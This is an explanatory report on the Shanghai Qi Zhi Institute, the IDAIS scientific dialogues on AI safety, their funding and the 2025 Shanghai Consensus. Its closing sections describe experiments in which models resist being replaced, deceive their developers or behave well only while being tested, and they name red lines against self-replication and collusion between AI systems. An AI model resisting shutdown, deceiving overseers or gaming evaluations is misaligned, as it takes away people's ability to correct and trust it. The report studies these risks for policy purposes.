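# The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the 2025 International Dialogue on AI Safety in Shanghai

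## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their donors

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院) is a research institute whose dean is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In July 2025 the institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were the Chinese partners of the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety, part of a series usually called IDAIS and run by the Safe AI Forum, a US nonprofit. Scientists from China and abroad discussed how people could lose control of advanced AI and issued a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus.

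The city of Shanghai supports the institute, so the meeting is relevant to the question of how far the Chinese state supports international work on AI safety. However, an institute can lend its name to a meeting without paying for it, or receive government money for research and spend none of it on a meeting. The dialogues were also almost two years old by the time of the Shanghai meeting and already had their own organiser, format and donors.

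### Talks between people who do not speak for governments

IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, which means policy talks between people who do not officially represent their governments, such as scientists and former officials. Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one". In "track 1.5" talks, officials join outside experts in an unofficial capacity. Track-two participants may know ministers well or even advise them, as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves.

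Governments send delegates to official talks to defend positions and, if needed, commit their state to something. The organisers of a track-two meeting choose the participants themselves, and none of them can make such commitments. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers of track-two meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advised treating the event as a joint inquiry and keeping it from becoming a negotiation. They also recommended the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and which is unusual in meetings between governments. Fynn Heide was then helping to run the first IDAIS meeting, so the handbook is partly an argument for his own project.

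The dialogues were modelled on the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957 when about thirty scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and presents IDAIS as a similar effort for AI. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, a partner in one of the dialogues, and the article's account is generous. Guest and colleagues were more cautious. Pugwash's founders believed that scientists could set national loyalties aside when they talked as scientists. Historians have found that they often could not, though the belief helped maintain some goodwill through the worst periods.

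The dialogues bring together scientists rather than retired ambassadors because technical questions more often have a right answer that people from rival countries can look for together. Guest and colleagues expected the habit of working together to carry over into harder conversations about policy. They also thought a published statement could be useful by itself. If American and Chinese developers each skip safety measures because they assume the other side will too, it helps for both to see that experts in the other country are worried.

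One argument against such meetings is that participants may accidentally reveal how to build more capable systems. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes a model easier to steer and therefore both safer and more useful, including to a geopolitical rival. They suggested topics with less of this risk, such as audits, national regulation and "red lines", meaning things an AI system must never do or be able to do. The IDAIS statements deal almost entirely with such topics. The meetings also carry a political risk, because officials at home may see the participants as amateurs meddling in foreign policy or as too friendly with an adversary. The Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear of such criticism.

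Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. This may limit what the Chinese participants can say at meetings like the one in Shanghai. It probably also makes it easier for them to bring a statement to officials' attention, which is a major purpose of the talks.

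### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

Four people convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yao; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, another Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. One stated purpose was to inform intergovernmental processes, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Center for Human-Compatible AI's release of 31 October, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), puts the meeting earlier that month. The IDAIS website dates the meeting to 31 October, but that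 is the day the statement came out.

The partners at Ditchley Park, all Western, were Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation. Yao's signature listed his posts at Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong but did not mention the Shanghai institute. The nineteen signatories called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. They also wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

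BAAI became the local partner for the second dialogue, held on 10 and 11 March 2024 at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace. FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names BAAI alongside the Safe AI Forum. The participants asked for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

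BAAI is a more official body than any of the partners at Ditchley Park. Guest and colleagues described it as a quasi-governmental organisation funded by the central government and the city of Beijing. So IDAIS had worked with a state-funded Chinese institution sixteen months before it worked with two in Shanghai. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The release does not identify the officials, and they could express enthusiasm in a private meeting without committing to anything. Still, their attendance is some evidence that the government was content for the talks to take place in the capital.

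The scientists held the third dialogue with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. They asked governments to treat AI safety as a "global public good", an area in which rival states cooperate because they all benefit. They wanted international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, and more money for methods of checking developers' and states' claims about safety. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), a news item from Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, gave readers in China the organisers' account.

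Policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the later part of the Venice meeting. The signatories listed on the IDAIS website also include a serving official, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator, so the dialogues are not clearly separate from track 1.5 diplomacy. Also listed are He Tianxing, a principal investigator at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, research scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both institutions that became partners for the next dialogue therefore had staff involved in IDAIS almost a year before it.

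It is hard to say how much influence these statements have had. In FAR.AI's release on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin stated that many governments, "including China", had used them as a reference when writing policy. Zhang is well placed to know, but as a convener he also has an interest in the statements being seen as influential, and his remark does not identify a particular law or regulation.

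### The Safe AI Forum

Heide worked on the first dialogue with Conor McGurk, and the two later founded the Safe AI Forum. Heide had been a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he studied AI progress and policy in China. His profile on FAR.AI's website, *Fynn Heide*, lists earlier jobs at three organisations that analyse Chinese policy.

The forum began in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity accepts donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own, keeps the accounts and is legally responsible for the spending. This lets the founders start work before the tax authorities have recognised them. Donors to the forum therefore paid FAR.AI.

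FAR.AI announced the forum's independence on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), after the forum had obtained 501(c)(3) status, the usual tax-exempt status of an American charity. The separation seems to have been gradual, since another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates it to the second half of 2024. Either way, the forum was legally separate from FAR.AI by the time of the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025.

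FAR.AI still has ties to the forum. Its founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity, and FAR.AI expected the two teams to stay in close contact because their missions overlap. Gleave also signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements.

The dialogues are the Safe AI Forum's best-known activity, but the forum also does research on AI governance, advises other nonprofits and runs workshops. A grant to the forum is therefore not necessarily for the dialogues.

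### Who has paid

Three funders have published grants to the forum. The Packard Foundation, a large Californian philanthropy, lists two under the forum's legal name on its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants, lists two from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. The remaining money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures lists two grants as a single undated total. The same entry appears among the related grants on Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* page.

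| Donor | Sum | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $500,000 | 2024 | General support of IDAIS |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $580,000 | 2024 | General support of the Safe AI Forum |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Not given | The forum's work on AI policy |

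The donors earmarked $950,000 of this for the dialogues. The other $1,747,513, about 65% of the total, went to the forum for general support or policy work. Tallinn's $580,000 was for general support, so the forum could have spent it on the dialogues too. It is less clear whether the policy grants could fund the dialogues, because a funder could reasonably count a dialogue as policy work or not. The dialogues probably received at least $950,000 from these donors, and possibly much more.

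Tallinn's two grants also show the change in the forum's legal position. Both belong to 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund names FAR AI, Inc. as the recipient of the $580,000 and the forum's own legal entity as the recipient of the $500,000. This fits the earlier of the two dates FAR.AI gives for the separation. The fund's lists for 2025 and 2026 contain no further grant to the forum. The only published grant dated 2026, when the series moved on to London, is Packard's $150,000, half of what Packard gave the year before.

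These figures are a minimum, since smaller or private donors may well exist. Most American charities of this size report their income and spending every year on a public tax return, Form 990, which would show the forum's total income. No such return had been found under the forum's legal name by December 2026.

None of the published funding comes from a Chinese source or an AI company, and IDAIS states on its website that it takes no funding from corporate AI labs. Guest and colleagues urged organisers, among other things, to seek neutral funding, and cited Pugwash as a warning. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for much of Pugwash, and the conferences lost credibility in the United States because Americans regarded him as soft on communism. If anything, IDAIS could face suspicion in Beijing instead, because its known donors are two American foundations and an Estonian.

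Packard's $300,000 is the closest match to the Shanghai meeting in year and purpose, but it should not be treated as that meeting's budget. Packard gave the money for the dialogues in general, and some of Tallinn's 2024 grant may still have been unspent. Grant lists also omit local partners' direct contributions, such as rooms, meals, interpreters or staff time. The organisers have published no breakdown of these costs for Shanghai or for Beijing, where BAAI was the partner.

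## The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and its support from the city, 2020 to early 2025

The city of Shanghai has supported the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute since it opened, so if the institute paid for rooms or interpreters at the July 2025 dialogue, some of the money may have come from the city. How likely this is depends on what kind of organisation the institute is and on the terms of the city's funding.

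### Yao's institute in Shanghai

According to *知彼知己* (陳, 2026), a background article for a Taiwanese news outlet, the institute opened in January 2020, and Yao started it as a legally independent non-profit with support from the Shanghai city government. The article is weak evidence for these details because it cites no founding documents and came out six years later, but other sources fit the outline. By 2021 the Shanghai AI Laboratory was describing Yao as the institute's dean, and the city has since covered the institute in its yearly reports on science.

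As a legally independent body, the institute can hire staff, sign contracts and hold money in its own name, but it is not necessarily private. Chinese non-profits include state-owned public institutions as well as organisations set up by scientists or companies, and 陳 did not specify which kind the institute is.

Yao was born in Shanghai and taught at several American universities, including Stanford and Princeton, before moving to Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2010 he founded Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which combines computer science with quantum physics. The Shanghai institute covers similar subjects and works with the Tsinghua institute to train young researchers. It also appoints professors from Tsinghua and universities in and near Shanghai, who keep their university jobs.

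These double appointments make it harder to tell which institution a scientist represents at an international meeting. Yao did not list the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute when he signed the first IDAIS statement, and he also had a role at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室), the other Chinese partner of the July 2025 dialogue. In a 2021 recruitment brochure, *全球校园招聘正式启动*, the laboratory presented him as one of its three lead scientists, alongside Tang Xiaoou, the founder of the AI company SenseTime, and Chen Jie, the president of Tongji University.

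Most of the institute's known research has little to do with the dangers that IDAIS discusses. In its annual progress report for 2023 (*上海科技进步报告*), Shanghai's municipal Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会) credited the institute with early hardware for a humanoid robot and with the "neural map prior", a mapping method for self-driving cars. The method uses a stored map from earlier trips to improve on what the car's sensors detect at the moment.

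The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality listed the institute's fields for 2025 as privacy computing, autonomous driving, computer architecture and medicine. Its partners included Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto. The commission reported that camera-based driver assistance from this work was widely used.

Privacy computing goes back to the "millionaires' problem", which Yao posed in 1982. In it, two rich people want to find out who is richer without telling each other how much they own. Solutions to the problem grew into a branch of cryptography called secure multi-party computation. It allows several hospitals, for example, to calculate a statistic from all their patients' records while each sees only its own records and the final result.

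The commission's summaries for 2023 and 2025 do not mention research on keeping advanced AI under control. 陳 included alignment, or work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but only as one part of the institute's theoretical programme. The subject became more visible in July 2026, when the institute and the Chinese AI developer StepFun announced a joint research centre on AI agents. Its topics include AI safety and the economics of networks of agents, according to *阶跃与上海期智研究院共建智能体前沿研究院* (2026), a short item from the Shanghai business news outlet 第一财经.

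### How the city supports new-type R&D institutions

The institute is a new-type R&D institution (新型研发机构), a Chinese category for research bodies outside the traditional system of universities and academies. Local governments register these institutions and may fund them. They usually have more freedom than universities in hiring and management.

In 2023, Shanghai issued general guidelines on them and trial rules for their registration and performance evaluation. The city aimed to have 20 leading institutions with international influence by 2025. It also wanted to encourage companies and other non-state founders to build 200 more, with money from a variety of investors.

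An institution first registers with the city, which sets the conditions and the procedure. Registration is especially important for institutions with non-state founders because, according to 上海市科学技术委员会, it brings them into the system through which the city monitors, guides and funds research bodies. In return, the city encourages them to take on public tasks in science. According to the report for 2025, the city had registered 36 institutions in all, far fewer than the 200 it had hoped for from non-state founders alone, though some institutions may operate without registering.

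The city then evaluates each institution's performance. Officials set milestones for original research, turning results into products, and helping local industry, and a designated officer follows the institution's progress. The rules also cover the forms of support available after an evaluation, so a poor result could presumably cost an institution money. None of the published criteria concerns international dialogue. A meeting on AI safety might improve an institute's reputation but would not obviously help it reach its milestones.

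Registration does not guarantee long-term funding. In its report for 2024, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality wrote that such funding went to institutions with "strategic tasks", meaning research that the authorities consider important for the country or the city. The next year's report gives the funding period as three to five years. The city decides each institution's purpose, assigns it tasks that fit that purpose and provides resources based on those tasks.

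Some of this money comes as a "budget plus negative list". Officials agree a budget and list forbidden uses, and the institution decides how to spend the money within those limits. In an ordinary research grant, officials approve spending item by item. The negative list lets scientists change direction without asking for permission each time.

In 2023 the city tried out new forms of support with the Qi Zhi Institute and other bodies. The commission named the institute alongside a technology institute for the Yangtze Delta and a centre for brain science. The three arrangements tested were the budget with a negative list, support through major projects, and support built around a top scientist. The last would suit the Qi Zhi Institute, which is led by a Turing Award winner, but it may have been in either of the others.

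This is better evidence of public support than the statement that the city helped to found the institute. The arrangement also affects how the institute could have spent the money. Under a negative list, it could pay for a conference from its general budget, without a separate grant, unless the list ruled this out. Project money would normally have to be spent on the project.

The commission's reports for 2023 and 2025 give no funding figure for the institute. The budgets of the city or of Xuhui, the institute's home district, may contain one. The institute also has industrial partners who may contribute, so without a figure it is impossible to say whether Shanghai pays for most of its work or only a small part.

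It is still fair to call the institute "government-backed" if that means the city helped create it, includes it in a public support system and chose it for a funding pilot. This does not mean that the institute is a government department or that officials direct its work on AI safety. The city's published reasons for supporting it are scientific and industrial.

### Yao's warnings about AI

The institute's part in safety diplomacy seems to come mostly from its dean, Yao. Besides convening IDAIS, he has warned Chinese officials and companies about AI. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual government-backed event in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", whether because of the nature of the machines or because people misuse them.

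In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest counted Yao among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Science* warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

Yao can probably say such things more safely than most Chinese scientists. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and many founders of Chinese AI companies studied in the "Yao Class", his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua. President Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter, which makes Yao difficult to dismiss as an outsider or an opponent of technology, though the letter is not an endorsement of his views on extinction.

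Yao's more recent remarks have been more practical. At a closed meeting in July 2026, he named three kinds of risk from the most advanced systems: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", which probably refers to people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. In response, he proposed open methods, common standards and tests that others can repeat. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a news item by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports these remarks. Yao also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests at the meeting.

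### CnAISDA and its launch in Paris

In February 2025, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Those institutes are government-backed organisations that work to reduce risks from AI, in some cases by testing new models.

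The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took more than a year to develop. Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which Chinese officials and scientists attended. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing showed enthusiasm for a Chinese version. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the Chinese institute, and some put up websites that claimed to represent it.

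A network let the government avoid choosing between them. The founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Two research organisations connected to the industry ministry are also members. Singer and colleagues were surprised that one of these, the China Center for Information Industry Development, was included, because it had done little work on AI. They suggested it might provide administrative help, or represent the interests of industrial development so that safety researchers did not dominate.

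BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the other ministry-linked organisation had already tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The Qi Zhi Institute had no comparable record, so it probably owed its place to Yao's reputation and foreign contacts.

The network made its first public appearance at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, a policy institute led by Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. The Qi Zhi Institute was therefore already hosting foreigners for talks on AI safety five months before the IDAIS meeting.

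At the event, CnAISDA presented a six-part proposal for international cooperation. Under the proposal, the United Nations would be the main forum for governance, and safety institutes would share their methods and discuss common risks. Other parts dealt with terrorism, disinformation, technical standards and help for countries with less AI expertise. CnAISDA also asked scientists and governments to agree on red lines and make sure the world could stop dangerous models from spreading or running.

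The English and Chinese versions differ on one of the most important points. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold is more demanding because someone has to define a level of risk in advance and check whether a model has reached it. The difference could be a translator's choice, but the proposal may have seemed firmer to foreign readers than to Chinese readers.

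The word order in the network's name also differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues thought this might be a way to stress safety abroad and growth at home.

Their study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, and it is the most detailed account of the network's origins. Oliver Guest, one of its three authors, had earlier worked with Fynn Heide to write the handbook on track-two dialogues, so he has some connection to this kind of diplomacy. The study's findings about CnAISDA's powers are nevertheless cautious.

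As of June 2025, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in conversations with other countries and their safety institutes. It also advised the government, but it showed few signs of testing models or supervising Chinese developers itself. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

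If the network has no budget, its members presumably pay for its events themselves. Government money for a member's general work could then support diplomacy without any official approving a grant for that purpose. The Paris launch could have been partly funded this way, but there is no direct evidence that the Qi Zhi Institute spent government money on it.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the network in Paris, wrote that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues considered such statements credible but could not determine what the support was or which part of the government gave it. One possibility was the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, which had become more active in AI policy. The support may have been money, or senior officials may have approved the plan and allowed the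 members to speak abroad as China's representatives. In the latter case, the network would have more official standing than an ordinary track-two dialogue.

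## The July 2025 meeting and the Shanghai Consensus

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened there the next day. The Qi Zhi Institute had not been a partner in IDAIS before, but its dean, Yao, had helped to start the series, which makes it hard to separate the institute's contribution from his own.

### Hosts and costs

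The organisers and a Chinese news report described the hosts differently. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Safe AI Forum hosted the event "in partnership with" the Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025), a short report on the state-run news site Huanqiu, lists the Qi Zhi Institute first and uses 主办, the usual term for an event's main organisers, for all three.

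The order may not mean much, because Chinese readers know Yao far better than they know a small American nonprofit. Chinese event notices also often name a separate body, the 承办, that makes the practical arrangements. Gu did not name one, so even the Chinese description does not establish that the institute booked or paid for the rooms.

Neither IDAIS nor Gu reported what the meeting cost or who paid for flights, hotels, meals and interpreters. IDAIS named the venues of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice dialogues but not the venue in Shanghai, so it is unclear whether the scientists met at the institute.

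Several arrangements would fit these facts. The Safe AI Forum had money for such expenses, including the Packard Foundation's 2025 grant for the dialogues. Either Chinese partner could have lent rooms and staff. WAIC may also have paid for some of the travel, since conferences often cover their speakers' fares, and Hinton, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield spoke there straight after the dialogue. If so, a government-backed event helped bring scientists to Shanghai without any money passing through the Qi Zhi Institute.

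It is also unclear who sent the invitations. On 2 July, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan, researchers at the Safe AI Forum, visited Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), whose director, Xue Lan, attended the dialogue three weeks later. I-AIIG (2025) reported that its vice dean hoped for a closer partnership with the forum. The visit may have been part of the preparations, but it is not evidence that Tsinghua helped choose the guests.

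### Participants and signatories

A copy of the IDAIS website lists 32 signatories of the Shanghai Consensus. Gelonghui's *WAIC 2025* (2025), an article on a Chinese site for investors, dates the signing to 25 July and mentions "over 20" experts. The two figures are compatible, especially as the 32 include three members of the forum's staff and a doctoral student, who may not have been counted as experts. The table groups the signatories by the first position IDAIS gives for each.

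| Type of institution | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 12 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager, Max Tegmark, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong, Chen Xin |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 3 | Andrew Yao, Xu Wei, He Tianxing |
| Other state-linked research bodies in China | 4 | Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Wei Kai and Hu Naying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) |
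| Companies | 3 | Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |
| Nonprofits and other safety organisations | 6 | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Brian Tse (Concordia AI), Fynn Heide, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan (Safe AI Forum) |
| No post given | 4 | Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme, Maria Eitel |

The categories overlap. Bowman also teaches at New York University, and Hendrycks advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. The table also understates the role of the Chinese state, because Tsinghua and Fudan are public universities.

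Fifteen of the 32 were from the Chinese side, counting Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Nine of them worked at institutions that I-AIIG lists as founders of CnAISDA: Tsinghua, the Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The unofficial dialogue and CnAISDA, which represents China abroad, therefore drew on many of the same people.

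All three signatories from the Qi Zhi Institute also had posts at Tsinghua. Yao and He had signed the Venice statement the year before, so Xu, a vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua, was the only new one. BAAI also supplied three signatories when it was the local partner in Beijing, but none in Shanghai. Local partners seem to bring some of their own scientists, which contributes to the meeting even if they provide no funding.

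The job titles on the website don't reliably show whom people represented. The site lists Yao as dean of the Qi Zhi Institute even under the 2023 Oxford statement, which he signed without that title. It probably shows each person's current posts under every statement.

Some signatories did not attend in person; Gu reported that Bengio took part remotely. At least one attendee, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, is not listed as a signatory, although two of the laboratory's researchers are. IDAIS does not explain why, and his absence from the list does not show that he disagreed with the text.

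Few large AI developers took part. The head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance had signed in Beijing, but neither company had a signatory in Shanghai. StepFun, later a research partner of the Qi Zhi Institute, was the only Chinese maker of large general-purpose models on the list. Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the only signatory from a large foreign developer. He and Zhu could not promise that their employers would follow the recommendations.

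### Evidence that current systems deceive

The statement concerns the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems. Its signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and cited examples of deception by existing models as evidence.

A model has the capability to deceive if it can do so when instructed, and the propensity to deceive if it sometimes does so without being told to. Propensity is more worrying because the model could mislead a developer even when nobody had asked it to lie.

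Much of the evidence available in 2025 came from artificial situations. Researchers would, for example, give a model a goal, let it discover a plan to replace it with another model, and see whether it tried to stop the replacement. These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The signatories' wording fits this evidence, since they wrote about "some" systems and did not claim that any had escaped human control.

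They were more tentative about the future, seeing growing evidence that advanced systems may deceive people and escape control, with catastrophic results. Even if every experiment is sound, this forecast also depends on the behaviour persisting or getting worse as models become more capable, and on developers not learning to detect and remove it in time.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, noted in its WAIC newsletter, *Special Edition* (2025), that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks mostly as a future concern. It saw the new wording as a sign of greater urgency but found much of the other content familiar. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the dialogue and signed the statement, so the newsletter is not an outside assessment.

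Chinese coverage made the statement sound newer than it was. Gu and Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, both presented it as the first call on governments and researchers worldwide to keep AI aligned and under human control. Their wording is so similar that they probably used the same announcement. The scientists in Beijing had already warned about loss of control, and three of their five red lines dealt with it, but Gu described the Beijing statement as being about preventing misuse and the Shanghai statement as being about control.

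### Safety assurance from developers

The first of the signatories' three demands was that companies building the most advanced models prove them safe. According to IDAIS's summary, developers should have to rigorously evaluate and red-team their models, with testers trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and monitor them before and after release. Gelonghui's list also includes third-party assessments, a way to switch a model off at any time, and compulsory disclosure of risks.

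Developers would do most of this work, but governments would have to require it. Otherwise a company that delayed a release for more testing could lose customers to one that did not.

A regulator could check from documents whether an outside body had tested a model and what it found, but would have more trouble judging whether the tests were good enough. A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and the signatories were worried about this kind of deception. Evaluators would probably need access to the model's internal workings and to records of how people use it, which companies may be reluctant to share.

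A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Nobody can recall the copies that users have downloaded, so almost all the assurance for these models has to come before release.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, had been more specific about what governments should do. It asked them to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. It also put the burden on developers to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, added a call for independent audits.

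Chinese companies were already making voluntary promises of this kind. During WAIC, CnAISDA's members released an updated set of commitments on safety teams, testing, data security and transparency about models. Five more companies joined, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, bringing the total to 22. CAICT, which had two signatories at the dialogue, helps run the scheme. Concordia AI found the published accounts of how companies put the commitments into practice too generic to reveal much about any one company. The Shanghai signatories were asking for something stricter than voluntary commitments, which a company can ignore without breaking the law.

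### Red lines that others can verify

The signatories also asked the international community to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Governments would have to negotiate the red lines, create the body and give its experts access to models. Developers would have to change or withhold any model that crossed a red line.

Most of the Beijing red lines were about what a system can do, such as copying itself, but in Shanghai the emphasis moved to how a system behaves.

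This affects how an inspector could check compliance. To test for an ability, evaluators try as hard as they can to make the model do something, such as copy itself to another computer. If skilled evaluators repeatedly fail, the model probably lacks the ability. To test behaviour, they must find out whether a model that *could* copy itself ever would. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave in a situation that nobody tested. However, a ban on abilities may be too broad, because the skills that let a model defend a computer network also help it attack one. A limit on behaviour would allow models with those skills.

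The Beijing signatories had recognized that deception could defeat checks on AI systems. The last red line on their list prohibited systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines. Deception was the main topic of the Shanghai meeting.

Verification between rival states adds political problems. Chinese and American developers might not let inspectors from the other country examine their best models, since the inspectors could learn how to build better ones. The two countries could agree on common tests, run them at home and exchange the results, but then each would have to trust the other's laboratories. As a strong incentive, the Beijing signatories had proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards. Neither IDAIS nor Concordia AI mentions this condition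 in its summary of the Shanghai demands. Gelonghui describes a "permanent global oversight body", which sounds more powerful than the coordinating body in the organisers' account.

At WAIC, within days of the meeting, one of the Chinese partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, released a risk management framework for developers that it had written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. In an accompanying technical report, researchers checked 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. Other laboratories can repeat or dispute the tests, which is a step towards verifiable limits, but the framework is guidance that does not bind other developers.

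### Safe-by-design research

The remaining demand was for investment in "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems built to be safe without relying on safeguards added afterwards. Gelonghui reported that both governments and companies were supposed to pay for this.

In his interview with Jin, Yao said he saw a need for it because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees that traditional algorithms often have. Designers of those algorithms can often prove that a procedure will always give the right answer. A developer of a large model trains it on examples and then tests it, but has no proof of how it will behave on inputs it has never seen.

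Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, is one way to get stronger guarantees. The Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a project at WAIC that applies this method to code that AI agents write. But to verify an entire model, researchers would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof, and nobody has a definition that covers everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do.

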